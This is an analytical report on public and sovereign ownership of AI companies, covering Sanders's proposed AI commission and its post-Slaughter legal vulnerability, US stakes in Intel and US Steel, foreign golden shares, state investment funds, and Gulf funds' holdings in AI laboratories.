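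The public would see only part of how the commission used that power. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes at least every quarter, but most of those votes would concern directors, pay and mergers. Arguments over models happen in board meetings. The bill requires a yearly report on those meetings, without confidential information that could affect the share price, but a drafting error means that, read literally, the report would be empty. It must cover the positions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, and another clause bars anyone who sits on such a board from being a commissioner.

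### Could the president dismiss the commissioners?

The commission's independence rests on a clause that lets the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, used the same words. President Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the clause protecting the commissioners was unconstitutional and that he could fire them. The Court reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his power, because otherwise voters could not hold him responsible for what they do.

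On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history. The federal government owned part of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress created in 1791, but the bank's directors answered only to private stockholders.

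Sanders's commission can reasonably argue that *Slaughter* doesn't apply to it. The Supreme Court pointed to three powers that made the FTC executive: issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing them in court. The commission would have none of these powers. It would vote shares, as any investor does, and the Court allowed for offices that carry no executive power. The First Bank also provides a precedent, since the government partly owned it but did not run it.

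A court would probably strike down the removal clause, because the arguments against it are stronger. The commission would be part of the Treasury, an executive department, and would use federal property to pursue economic goals set by Congress. The Court described carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power, and outvoting a company's other owners for the sake of worker welfare looks much like that. The First Bank's directors were independent because private stockholders chose them, but the president would choose the commissioners.

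The Supreme Court would probably leave the rest of Sanders's bill in place. In earlier, similar cases, it has struck down only the removal protection and let the agency continue. The president would then probably be able to dismiss, at any time, the members of a commission that holds half the votes in every large American AI company. The Court ruled in the same month that Sanders published his bill, and the text does not account for the ruling.

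Congress could repair some of the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree, before a commission can act. If the commission needed five votes out of seven, the four members of one party would need another member's vote. A president could still fire the dissenters, but their replacements would need the Senate's consent, and the commission could not act until they took office. In the meantime, Bramble's private shareholders would decide every ordinary vote, and mergers and charter changes could not pass because they need a majority of all shares.

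Another fix would be to put the shares in a private trust whose trustees the government doesn't appoint. Citizens could elect them, for instance. Who appoints the trustees matters because in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, even though the law creating it called it a private company. The Court did so because Congress had set Amtrak up to serve public aims and the government appointed most of its directors.

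### What the government got from Intel

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out far more modest terms for its deal with the government. The Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion, nearly all of it already promised in grants, for up to 433.3 million shares. Of these, 158.7 million stay in escrow until Intel receives $3.2 billion under a defence chip programme. If Intel never receives some of that money, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares.

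The government's stake in Intel brings no board seat and no right to information. The Department of Commerce must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any the board doesn't recommend. It may vote freely only when a proposal would break the agreement, damage Intel's relationship with the government or keep Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier told CNBC that the shares would be non-voting, Fortune reported. Non-voting shares would have left other shareholders' voting power intact, but shares pledged to the board add votes to management's side. With 9.9% of the votes already committed, anyone trying to defeat the board needs 55.5% of the rest. The public stake has therefore made Intel's managers slightly harder to hold to account. Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence.

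One part of the deal does serve a security goal, which is the government's wish to keep Intel's foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, in American hands. Commerce also received warrants for 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of the foundry. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) valued the main holding at $42 billion in July, or about $97 a share. At that price, if Intel sold control of the foundry, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $23 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants make such a sale very expensive until they expire in 2030, but they don't forbid it.

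In exchange for the shares, the government released Intel from most of its obligations under the original grant agreement. Roytburg reports that the deal also cancelled terms on an earlier $2.2 billion that let the government reclaim money or share in profits. The government has agreed not to use its shares against the board. The investment has gone very well so far, but the deal reduced what the government could formally require of Intel.

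The government still has plenty of informal influence. Before Intel announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, telephoned Lutnick. Lutnick approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026), though the government bought none of the new shares. Intel's summary of the agreement includes no Commerce veto over share sales. Tan may just have been keeping his largest shareholder informed, as many chief executives would.

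But the government had shown its power over Intel before it owned any shares. In August 2025 Trump publicly demanded Tan's resignation. Internal Intel notes disclosed in a shareholder's lawsuit describe a call soon afterwards in which a Commerce Department lawyer told the company not to mistake the proposal for "a negotiation". *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan 2026) reports that the lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but said a refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. The board recorded in its minutes that the economic terms were unattractive, and approved the deal two days later. The shareholder who sued calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

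If the notes are accurate, the government's power over Intel came from grants, regulation and the president's public attacks. The shares resulted from that power, and it's hard to tell how much they have added to it.

### Thirty deals and no public ledger

Since January 2025, the US government has taken or agreed to take direct stakes in companies through thirty deals worth $26.7 billion in total, the largest of which is with Intel. The count comes from *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a tracker run by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, because the government doesn't publish its own. Roytburg found the holdings spread across at least four agencies, with 17 deals at Commerce alone. There are no public securities filings for stakes in companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange.

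Citizens need to be able to find the government's shareholdings to hold officials to account for them, and the federal budget doesn't help much. It records the purchase of shares as spending and has few ways to show what they are worth later, so the rise in the Intel stake from $8.9 billion to $42 billion appears in no budget document. When the government took stakes in banks and carmakers in 2008, Congress created an oversight panel and a special inspector general who reported every quarter, but the current portfolio has neither.

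The legal authority for buying stakes is also thin. *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, written by a former Pentagon official and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Congress has let only a handful of bodies buy equity, including the agencies for overseas development finance and small business. The Departments of Commerce, Energy and Defense rely instead on laws about chips and defence production, which earlier governments used for grants and loans. It argues that stakes can be useful where markets neglect something the armed forces need, such as rare-earth magnets, but that Congress should define when the government may take them and outlaw conflicts of interest.

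The quantum-computing deals show how little the public learns. In May 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with nine companies for $2.013 billion in support, including $1 billion for IBM and $375 million for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries (*Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*, 2026). Manufacturing Dive reports that the stakes in the seven smaller companies would be minority holdings without control. GlobalFoundries would give Commerce a stake of about 1%, but Commerce did not disclose the size of the other eight stakes, according to SiliconANGLE's *US issues $2B+ in grants to IBM, others for quantum computing initiatives* (2026). By September, Commerce had signed final awards with five of the nine companies (Global Trade Alert, *United States of America*, 2026). So far there is no sign that any of these stakes has changed what a company does.

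### Golden shares in the United States, China and Japan

The US Steel share is the exception in this portfolio. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, a review by the investment bank Jefferies, calls it the most governance-intensive instrument the government holds. The government obtained the share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividends, but US Steel needs the president's consent to close or idle certain plants, move production abroad, leave Pittsburgh or cut the investment that Nippon promised.

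The government has already used its golden share in US Steel, or at least threatened to. In September 2025 the company told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive that Trump would block the move, and the company reversed its decision within days. This is the clearest evidence from any American stake that the government gained power over a company decision and used it.

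It is less reassuring about democratic control. The company's charter gives the veto to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. The charter doesn't require him to publish his reasons or consult Congress.

In China, state-backed investors hold "special management shares", usually about 1%, in the subsidiaries through which some large internet companies operate. In 2020, one such investor paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a social network. According to Weibo's filings, the investor can appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. A state-backed investor also bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and gained one of three board seats.

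There seems to be no public record of these directors using a veto, but the shares may still matter. Managers who know that an official sits on the board may drop a plan before anyone has to veto it. Chinese officials can also use the law to order a company to remove content, so they may not need a veto, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the shares from that of the law.

The Japanese government has invested ¥100 billion in Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido, and has taken a golden share in it. The share lets the government veto important management decisions, and is mainly meant to keep the company's technology out of foreign hands. There is no public report of the government using this veto. Rapidus also depends on more than ¥1.7 trillion in promised state support, so it would be unlikely to defy the government even without the share.

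A golden share works best when officials can name the dangerous decision in advance, such as closing a steel mill or selling Bramble to a foreign buyer. They would have more trouble listing the risky ways to train or use a model, because nobody has thought of some of them yet.

### The state as owner and regulator

Opponents of public stakes worry most about a state that regulates companies it also owns. Lutnick's position shows how this conflict might arise. Calcalist's *Intel CEO sought help from Nadella and Huang before meeting Trump*, which carries reporting by Reuters, cites a source familiar with the administration as saying that Lutnick now had an incentive to take calls about Intel's manufacturing. Foreign chipmakers with American factories feared that officials would steer customers to Intel. A Commerce official denied this and said that Lutnick talked to all parties. But Stan reports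 that the lawyer who pressed Intel to accept the deal had told it to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Nobody has shown that officials pushed a particular customer towards Intel. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel within weeks of the deal but has not committed to making its chips there.

A state that owns AI shares also gains a reason to favour growth. If a safety rule cost the large AI companies $10 billion a year in taxable profit, the federal government would at present lose $2.1 billion in tax. Under Sanders's bill, the public's combined claim through tax and shares would shrink by $6.05 billion, nearly three times as much. If Congress paid the fund's returns to citizens, voters might resist a rule that lowered their yearly payment. But owning shares would also give the state more reason to prevent an accident that could ruin the industry.

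Public shareholdings also allow patronage, because an official who can choose which companies get money, and on what terms, can reward friends. The former Pentagon official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations sees a risk of favouritism in the current deals. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to Roytburg. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the assets in a trust. Even so, a president who owns shares in a company can profit from his own decisions about it.

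The most serious fear is that public ownership would combine the AI companies' power with the president's. A government that controlled the boards of the leading laboratories could obtain their best models for surveillance, or deny them to its critics, without a new law from Congress. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would rather have governments build their own AI than take shares in private companies. Senator Sanders's aim is the opposite, but after *Slaughter* the fear applies directly to his commission.

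Supporters have three main replies, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

- **Firewalls**, such as the separate fund that Kalash proposes, help with the conflict between owner and regulator, because a safety inspector would have no contact with the people who manage the shares. They do much less about a president who supervises both offices, and nothing about the public's interest in higher profits.
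- **Independent trustees** address patronage and the fear of executive control. Norway's state fund, which publishes its votes at thousands of companies, is the usual model. But trustees are independent only if the president can't dismiss them, which in the United States probably means keeping them outside the government.
- **Non-voting shares** take away the formal power to run a company. This is the simplest protection against executive control, but it also gives up the democratic control that Sanders wants. It doesn't remove informal influence, as Tan's call to Lutnick suggests, or the interest in growth.

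None of these replies answers the objection about growth, but a smaller or more diverse holding would. If AI companies made up a twentieth of a fund that owned shares across the whole economy, a costly safety rule would barely affect the fund's value, and the fund might even gain if the rule prevented damage to the other companies it held. OpenAI's proposed fund, which would also invest outside the AI industry, is better designed in this respect than the one in Sanders's bill.

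### One owner of half of every rival

Sanders's fund would own half of every large AI company in the country, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies compete to take business from each other, but an owner of all of them gains little when one takes business from another.

Suppose Bramble has one rival, Thistle. A price cut by Bramble would earn it an extra $100 million and cost Thistle $150 million. Someone who owns only Bramble would favour the cut. The fund, which owns half of each company, would gain $50 million from Bramble and lose $75 million from Thistle, so it would rather Bramble kept its prices high.

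What Bramble does then depends on who owns the other half. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a formula for this in 2000. It assumes that managers weigh each owner's interests by that owner's control of the company. Bramble's managers then maximise Bramble's profit plus λ times Thistle's profit, where

λ = Σ(control of Bramble × stake in Thistle) ÷ Σ(control of Bramble × stake in Bramble),

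and each sum runs over all of Bramble's owners. If a founder with no shares in Thistle owns the other half of Bramble, λ = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The managers count the price cut as worth $100 million minus $75 million, and go ahead. If thousands of small shareholders own the other half, each of them adds almost nothing to the sums, and λ is close to 1. The price cut now counts as a loss of $50 million, and Bramble behaves as if it had merged with Thistle.

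Real managers may not behave this way. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found in 2018 that American airline tickets cost 3% to 7% more because the same investment funds owned shares in competing airlines, but Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the evidence in 2022 and found no such effect. Those funds owned far less than half of each airline and did not choose its directors. Sanders's fund would have much more influence, though its commissioners would have a legal duty to promote competition and would not personally gain from higher profits.

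The bill tries to solve the problem by banning the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct or has that effect. But the same seven commissioners would appoint its representatives on rival boards, and each representative would learn their company's plans. If they reported back in any detail, the commission would know every laboratory's secrets, and foreign spies could look for them all in one place.

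The ban also conflicts with the best safety argument for owning half of every company. A laboratory that delays a risky model loses customers to rivals that don't, so each has a reason to hurry. A shared owner could have them all wait for the same tests, but that would probably count as coordinating their conduct, since release timing is one of the main ways they compete. The commission could slow only Bramble without breaking the ban, but Bramble's customers could then move to a rival with an equally risky model.

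Congress could exempt safety measures from the ban, but companies might then call a delay a safety measure when its main effect was to keep prices up. The bill assigns no one to distinguish real safety measures from such delays. The FTC and the Justice Department normally police competition, but both answer to the president, who could probably also dismiss the commissioners.

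## How do state investment funds choose what to back, and how well do they do it?

Most state funds start with a sum of money and a mandate that sets out what they may spend it on, then choose which companies to fund. How well they do depends largely on where the money comes from and how their results are judged. The fund in Sanders's bill would never have to choose an investment, because the tax would give it half of every company that qualifies.

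### Norway, Alaska, Germany and Singapore

Saule Omarova's *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs* (2026) sorts state investment bodies into sovereign wealth funds, development banks and state holding companies, and examines a successful example of each.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, built from oil and gas revenue, is the largest in the world. It held about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2025 and owns almost 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government normally spends no more than the fund's expected return, which covers nearly 20% of the government's budget. The fund has no lenders to repay, so it can hold an investment for decades.

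Omarova values the fund mainly for its influence on companies. The fund refuses to invest in some, such as General Dynamics, which makes parts for nuclear weapons, and presses others to change. She says years of talks with the fund led the Italian oil company Eni to withdraw from onshore operations in the Niger Delta, though Eni may have had its own reasons to leave. But the fund's ethical rules were easy to suspend. In November 2025 Norway's parliament halted new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

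A fund like Norway's could hold a small stake in every AI company, but it would be poorly suited to building an AI industry at home because its purpose is to invest surplus revenue, mostly abroad. *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), a review by IFSWF, the international association of such funds, found that they still invest across a wide range of sectors, not only in AI.

Alaska runs a smaller fund, worth $86.4 billion in March 2026, and pays part of its earnings to residents, recently about $1,000 to $2,000 each per year. After voters created the fund in 1976, legislators argued for four years over whether it should act as a development bank for local businesses, and decided it should simply invest. The payment is so popular that Alaskan politicians hardly dare cut it. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed raising it while cutting education and public services, and faced a recall campaign.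 An AI fund that paid citizens every year would probably come under similar pressure to put the payment ahead of its other aims.

Germany's development bank, KfW, mostly lends. It had more than €560 billion of assets at the end of 2023, and raises most of its money by selling bonds that the federal government guarantees. This lets it finance far more than its owners could pay for out of taxes. In one programme for energy-efficient buildings, total investment came to three times what KfW had committed. But a bank funded this way has to pay its bondholders, so it favours projects that bring in money fairly soon. It could finance a data centre with paying tenants much more easily than research on AI safety, which may never earn anything.

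Singapore's government set up Temasek, a state holding company, in 1974 and gave it shares in 35 companies that the state already controlled, so that officials could concentrate on policy. Temasek still controls some national companies, such as Singapore Airlines, but it also invests in start-ups and abroad, and its portfolio stood at S$434 billion ($324 billion) in March 2025. Omarova thinks this form suits new technology best, because a holding company can take control of a young business and stay invested indefinitely. That power also makes the form hard to copy in a democracy. Singapore's law doesn't require Temasek to publish its finances, although it publishes the main figures. The country's president must approve appointments to its board.

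### The American fund that has not appeared

In February 2025 President Trump ordered his Treasury and Commerce secretaries to plan a sovereign wealth fund for the United States. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would "monetize the asset side of the U.S. balance sheet", but the announcement did not specify what the fund would buy or where its money would come from. The Wilson Center's *Building a US Sovereign Fund* advised the planners to first ask why private investors had failed to finance whatever the fund was meant to support.

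No fund has followed. The investment newsletter Aroko wrote in mid-2026 that the plan had quietly stalled. That is thin evidence on its own, but it fits with how officials have bought stakes instead, one deal at a time through several departments. The United States has thus acquired a large portfolio without first deciding its purpose.

Omarova proposes that Congress create a National Investment Authority. A governing board would write a national investment strategy, and two public corporations would carry it out. One would lend for infrastructure. The other, nicknamed Nicky Mac, would run investment funds that buy shares in companies. Pension funds would put money into these funds but have no say in what they buy. Neither corporation would have to make a profit. The Federal Reserve would stand ready to buy the infrastructure lender's bonds and lend to Nicky Mac, so that both could wait for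 slow projects to mature.

Her model is the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which the US government founded in 1932 to revive lending during the Depression. By 1934 it was the country's largest investor and held votes in thousands of companies, which it used to limit dividends and executives' pay. But in 1951 a Senate subcommittee reported on favouritism and political influence in its lending.

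Omarova's safeguards include yearly audits, open competition for funding and a Public Interest Council of outside experts, which could criticise the Authority but not overrule it. Two parts of the design look weak. Nicky Mac could guarantee pension funds their money back on unprofitable projects and pay them a bonus based on experts' estimates of how much those projects would add to economic growth. If the experts were too optimistic, the public would overpay. The board's independence is also doubtful after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the board, like the FTC, would have power to make rules.

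### Influence, insurance and income

*Lead, Own, Share* (2025), a paper posted by Matrice Jacobine on the forum LessWrong, considers how states could adapt strategic, stabilisation and savings funds to buy computing infrastructure, the supply chains behind it and shares in the leading AI laboratories. Because these funds have different purposes, they would have reason to buy different things.

| Fund | Purpose | What it would have reason to buy |
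|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Influence over how companies develop AI | Large stakes, with votes or vetoes, in laboratories, data centres and chip suppliers |
| Stabilisation | Insurance against an economic shock | Assets that are easy to sell and keep their value during the shock |
| Savings | Long-term income for citizens or the budget | Small stakes in thousands of companies, some of them in AI |

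Insurance is the hardest of these to get right, because it depends on which shock the government fears. AI shares would be good insurance against the loss of wage taxes that worries Bearer-Friend and Polcz. If the government fears a crash in AI investment, the fund should buy government bonds, because AI shares would be about the worst asset it could hold.

One fund would struggle to serve all these purposes. A stabilisation fund has to sell assets in a crisis, but a strategic fund loses its votes when it sells its shares. A savings fund aims to spread its money widely, so its stake in any one laboratory is too small to influence it.

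*Lead, Own, Share* argues that public funds would be more flexible than leaving AI to the market or relying on regulation alone. They may be more flexible, but a fund can influence only the companies that sell it shares, while a safety law applies to every AI laboratory in the country.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain launched its Sovereign AI fund in April 2026 and has since enlarged it to more than £600 million. It is a strategic fund that invests like a private venture investor, buying shares in young British companies for £1 million to £10 million at a time. Its chair, James Wise, said in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) that it backs companies it considers national priorities, but "on commercial terms".

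Companies can also get up to a million hours of processor time on public supercomputers and faster visas for the people they hire. In exchange, the fund can take a right of first refusal, the first chance to buy shares when the company next raises money, according to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. *State capital meets supercomputing*, a note by another law firm, Bristows, pointed out that other national funds often make companies promise to keep their research in the country, and that it was not yet clear whether this fund would.

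The fund first bought shares in five companies: Callosum (computing infrastructure), Ineffable Intelligence (AI that learns from experience), Isomorphic Labs (drug discovery), CuspAI (new materials) and OLIX (chip design, described in the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*). None of the five works mainly in trust, safety and assurance, one of the fund's six priority sectors. The fund's stakes may also be tiny, since CuspAI was worth about £2 billion when the fund invested and the usual maximum of £10 million would have bought about 0.5% of it.

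The criteria for success don't include safety either. Kanishka Narayan, a minister, told Parliament in May 2026 that the government would judge the fund by whether it grows important AI companies and keeps them in Britain, attracts private money and strengthens the wider industry (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). Those measures give a fund manager no particular reason to prefer a company that tests models for dangerous flaws to one that sells chatbots. A company owned by the science and technology department will hold the shares, and the department also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests models. Kalash proposed keeping public stakes away from regulators to avoid this arrangement.

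In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA finances, instead looks for products that can help intelligence agencies within about three years, Omarova explains. If a product sells well but the agencies don't adopt it, In-Q-Tel counts the investment as a failure. This idea of security is narrow and hard for the public to check, but it gives the fund's staff a reason to care about something besides profit. The UK government says it is significantly raising the annual budget of its own National Security Strategic Investment Fund.

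South Korea's National Growth Fund, which opened in December 2025, aims to supply 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) over five years to AI, chips, batteries and other advanced industries. About 30 trillion won is for AI, roughly 30 times the original size of the British fund. Half of the total should come from government-guaranteed bonds, and the rest from private investors and banks. The fund will lend much of the money, so despite its name it is closer to KfW than to Norway's fund, and bondholders will expect their interest whether or not the AI companies succeed. It is too new to have produced results.

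### China's guidance funds

China has by far the longest record of state venture investing in AI. Its government guidance funds raise money from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and banks. They buy shares in businesses or put money into other funds that do. Many have to invest in their own city or province.

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced this money through up to four layers of funds to the companies that received it. They found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies, though the study counted a company as AI if its registered business included terms such as "big data" or "automation". Across all industries, 82% of the government funds' investments went through other funds. This brings in professional investors but gives officials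 less say over which companies get the money.

Many local governments turned to these funds because they could no longer hand out subsidies so freely. A 2014 amendment to China's Budget Law restricted local borrowing, and a government notice the same year stopped local authorities from setting their own subsidy rates. Officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they bought shares instead. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) found in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that cities that had relied most on subsidies increased their state venture investment most after the reform.

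### Does state money bring in private money?

Beraja and colleagues found that 71% of Chinese AI companies with both state and private venture money got the state's first, but their other figures make this look less impressive. Of the 9,623 AI companies with state money, only 4,115 also had private venture money. If the state came first in 71% of those, about 2,900 companies got state money and later private money, while about 5,500 got only state money. Private investors had therefore followed the state into roughly a third of the companies it reached first, although some of the others were young and may have attracted private money since.

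Even when private investors follow the state into a company, the state's investment may not be the reason. Suppose state and private funds independently choose the same 100 companies, but the state invests in each company's second year and private funds in its fourth. State money would come first in all 100 cases without causing any of the private investment. There is good reason to expect a gap like this in China, because state funds are spread fairly evenly across the country, while private funds cluster on the rich coast and may not notice an inland company until it has grown.

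Two of the study's other results suggest that state money has some effect. Private investors were more likely to follow when officials had chosen a company directly than when the money had come through another fund, and the difference was larger for companies with little track record. This pattern would be expected if private investors treat the state's choice as a sign of either quality or future government contracts. Beraja and colleagues could not identify the mechanism, and accept that political connections and corruption may explain part of the pattern.

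Cheng and colleagues come closer to showing cause, because the Budget Law applied to every city at once and no city chose it. They compared cities that had depended heavily on subsidies with those that had not. After the reform, the subsidy-dependent cities gained more private venture investment and more patents, and new companies there were fewer but better funded. This is reasonable evidence that buying shares works better than handing out subsidies. It is weaker evidence on whether a government that gives no subsidies should start a fund, and the study covers all industries rather than just AI.

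Comparing cities also can't show what happened nationally. Venture investment in China was one and a half times Europe's in 2020, but by 2024 it had fallen to $33 billion, less than Europe's, according to Science Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system*. A slower economy and the departure of foreign investors probably explain much of the fall, but whatever private money the state funds attracted did not make up for it.

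### Growth, waste and corruption

The companies that Chinese state funds choose seem to do fairly well. Beraja and colleagues measured performance by the number of software products a company had made. Privately backed companies had made about three times as many as state-backed ones by the time they received their funding. State-backed companies then increased their output by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than privately backed companies, but still made fewer products in total. A company that starts with few products can have a high growth rate without adding many. For example, going from one product to six is 500% growth, while going from three to fifteen is only 400% growth but adds more than twice as many products.

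These counts also do not show whether anyone wanted the software or whether the funds made money. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the results justify the spending.

It is also unclear how much risk the state takes. Cheng and colleagues found that state funds prefer more mature companies with more registered capital, while Beraja and colleagues found that they back companies with less software. Both could be true if officials often choose established businesses that are new to AI. That might be sensible, or officials might be avoiding the young companies that most need public money for fear of being blamed if one fails.

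Funds with good average results can still make some very bad investments, and the best-known cases are in chipmaking. HSMC, a company in Wuhan partly owned by a district government, announced plans worth about 128 billion yuan and closed in 2021 without selling a chip. In 2022 Chinese investigators opened corruption inquiries into several people connected with the state's main chip fund, including its president. Regional governments also waste money by competing with each other, because each wants its own AI company whether or not it has the engineers. In January 2025 the central government told officials to stop setting up funds to lure businesses from elsewhere.

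Some good companies never apply for state investment. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment in China by Colonnelli, Li and Liu, who found that businesses often resist investors with state links because they expect interference in management. A state fund that asks for more control may therefore have a worse pool of companies to choose from.

### One investment from start to finish

Suppose a British start-up called Sorrel makes software that detects attempts to steal AI models. It needs £10 million, and private investors will put in only £2 million because it has few customers. A state fund considers supplying the rest.

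The fund first has to work out why private investors are holding back. Sorrel's software might protect the whole country while only the companies that buy it pay, which would be a good reason for the state to invest. Or the software might not work very well. A fund with a security goal in its mandate could choose Sorrel over a more profitable chatbot company. But a minister might prefer a third company that promises 200 jobs in a town the government needs to win at the next election, and could probably call that a national priority too.

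The fund agrees to pay £8 million for a fifth of Sorrel. Its bargaining power is greatest before it pays. It could require an annual independent security test with published results, and the government's consent before any sale of Sorrel to a foreign buyer. Each condition would make Sorrel a little less attractive to later investors. A fund that promises to match private investors' terms will find it hard to ask for any of these conditions.

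Someone also has to enforce the conditions. The fund might pay £5 million at once and hold back £3 million until Sorrel passes its first test. If Sorrel fails, refusing the second payment could bankrupt a company that the minister praised in a speech a year earlier. The fund's managers would lose their investment too, so everyone involved would have a reason to accept a promise to do better next time.

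Three years later an American company offers £300 million for Sorrel. If Sorrel has issued no more shares, the fund would get £60 million, and taxpayers would have made £52 million. The fund should sell if it is judged on value for money, but refuse if it is judged on keeping important companies in Britain. A right of first refusal on new shares wouldn't help, because the buyer wants the existing ones, and a fifth of the votes may not be enough to stop the other owners from selling. Without a veto in the original agreement, the government would have to rely on its power to review foreign takeovers, which it would have had without investing anything.

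## What do foreign sovereign funds get when they finance AI companies?

Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have all put state money into American AI laboratories since 2024. In return, they might get profits, voting rights, information about the companies, and goodwill that helps them obtain chips and data centres at home. Governments that screen foreign investment look mainly for voting rights and inside information. As far as the public record shows, the Gulf funds have received very little of either.

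### Who has bought what

The most active buyer is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that owns parts of the competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, owns shares in Anthropic and xAI. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, bought into xAI around the time SpaceX absorbed it. The main purchases appear in Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) and Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026).

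| Investor | Company | Date | Whole round | Investor's own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion | Not public |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | Not public |
| MGX | xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | Not public |
| HUMAIN | xAI | February 2026 | $20 billion (the same round) | $3 billion |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | Not public |
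| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | Not public |
| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Not public |

The size of a funding round is a poor guide to what any one fund contributed. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February, but shortly beforehand it was discussing a contribution of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Even $900 million would have been 3% of the round. Foreign state money also comes from outside the Gulf. GIC (2026), which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led Anthropic's May round with five private investors, and Temasek also took part.

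Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, founded MGX in 2024. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also chairs G42 and is the Emirates' national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president. MGX also takes money from outside investors. *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that it closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Outside money reduces the state's share of the profits, but Sheikh Tahnoon remains chair.

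### Returns, votes, information and goodwill

Foreign sovereign funds have earned high returns. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson put the unrealised gain on the fund's Anthropic shares at about $20 billion after their first day of trading. That gain equals about 1.1% of Anthropic's value that evening, so MGX must own a little more than 1% of the company. Qatar invested when Anthropic was worth $183 billion. If it kept its shares, they were worth roughly seven times what it paid at the time of the listing, allowing for dilution in the two funding rounds in between.

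An investor's share of a company can shrink quickly. HUMAIN called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, but its holding became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. The merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and HUMAIN's $3 billion is 0.24% of that.

If MGX has ordinary voting shares, a 1.1% stake in Anthropic gives it about 0.8% of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes a special founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust elects most of the directors. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes, including the two largest, Amazon and Google (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Those two stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the listing price, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and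 Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

The Gulf funds have no more obvious power at the other two laboratories. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Elon Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX. EnterpriseAM noted that it was unclear whether MGX's investments would bring board seats, and none has been reported since.

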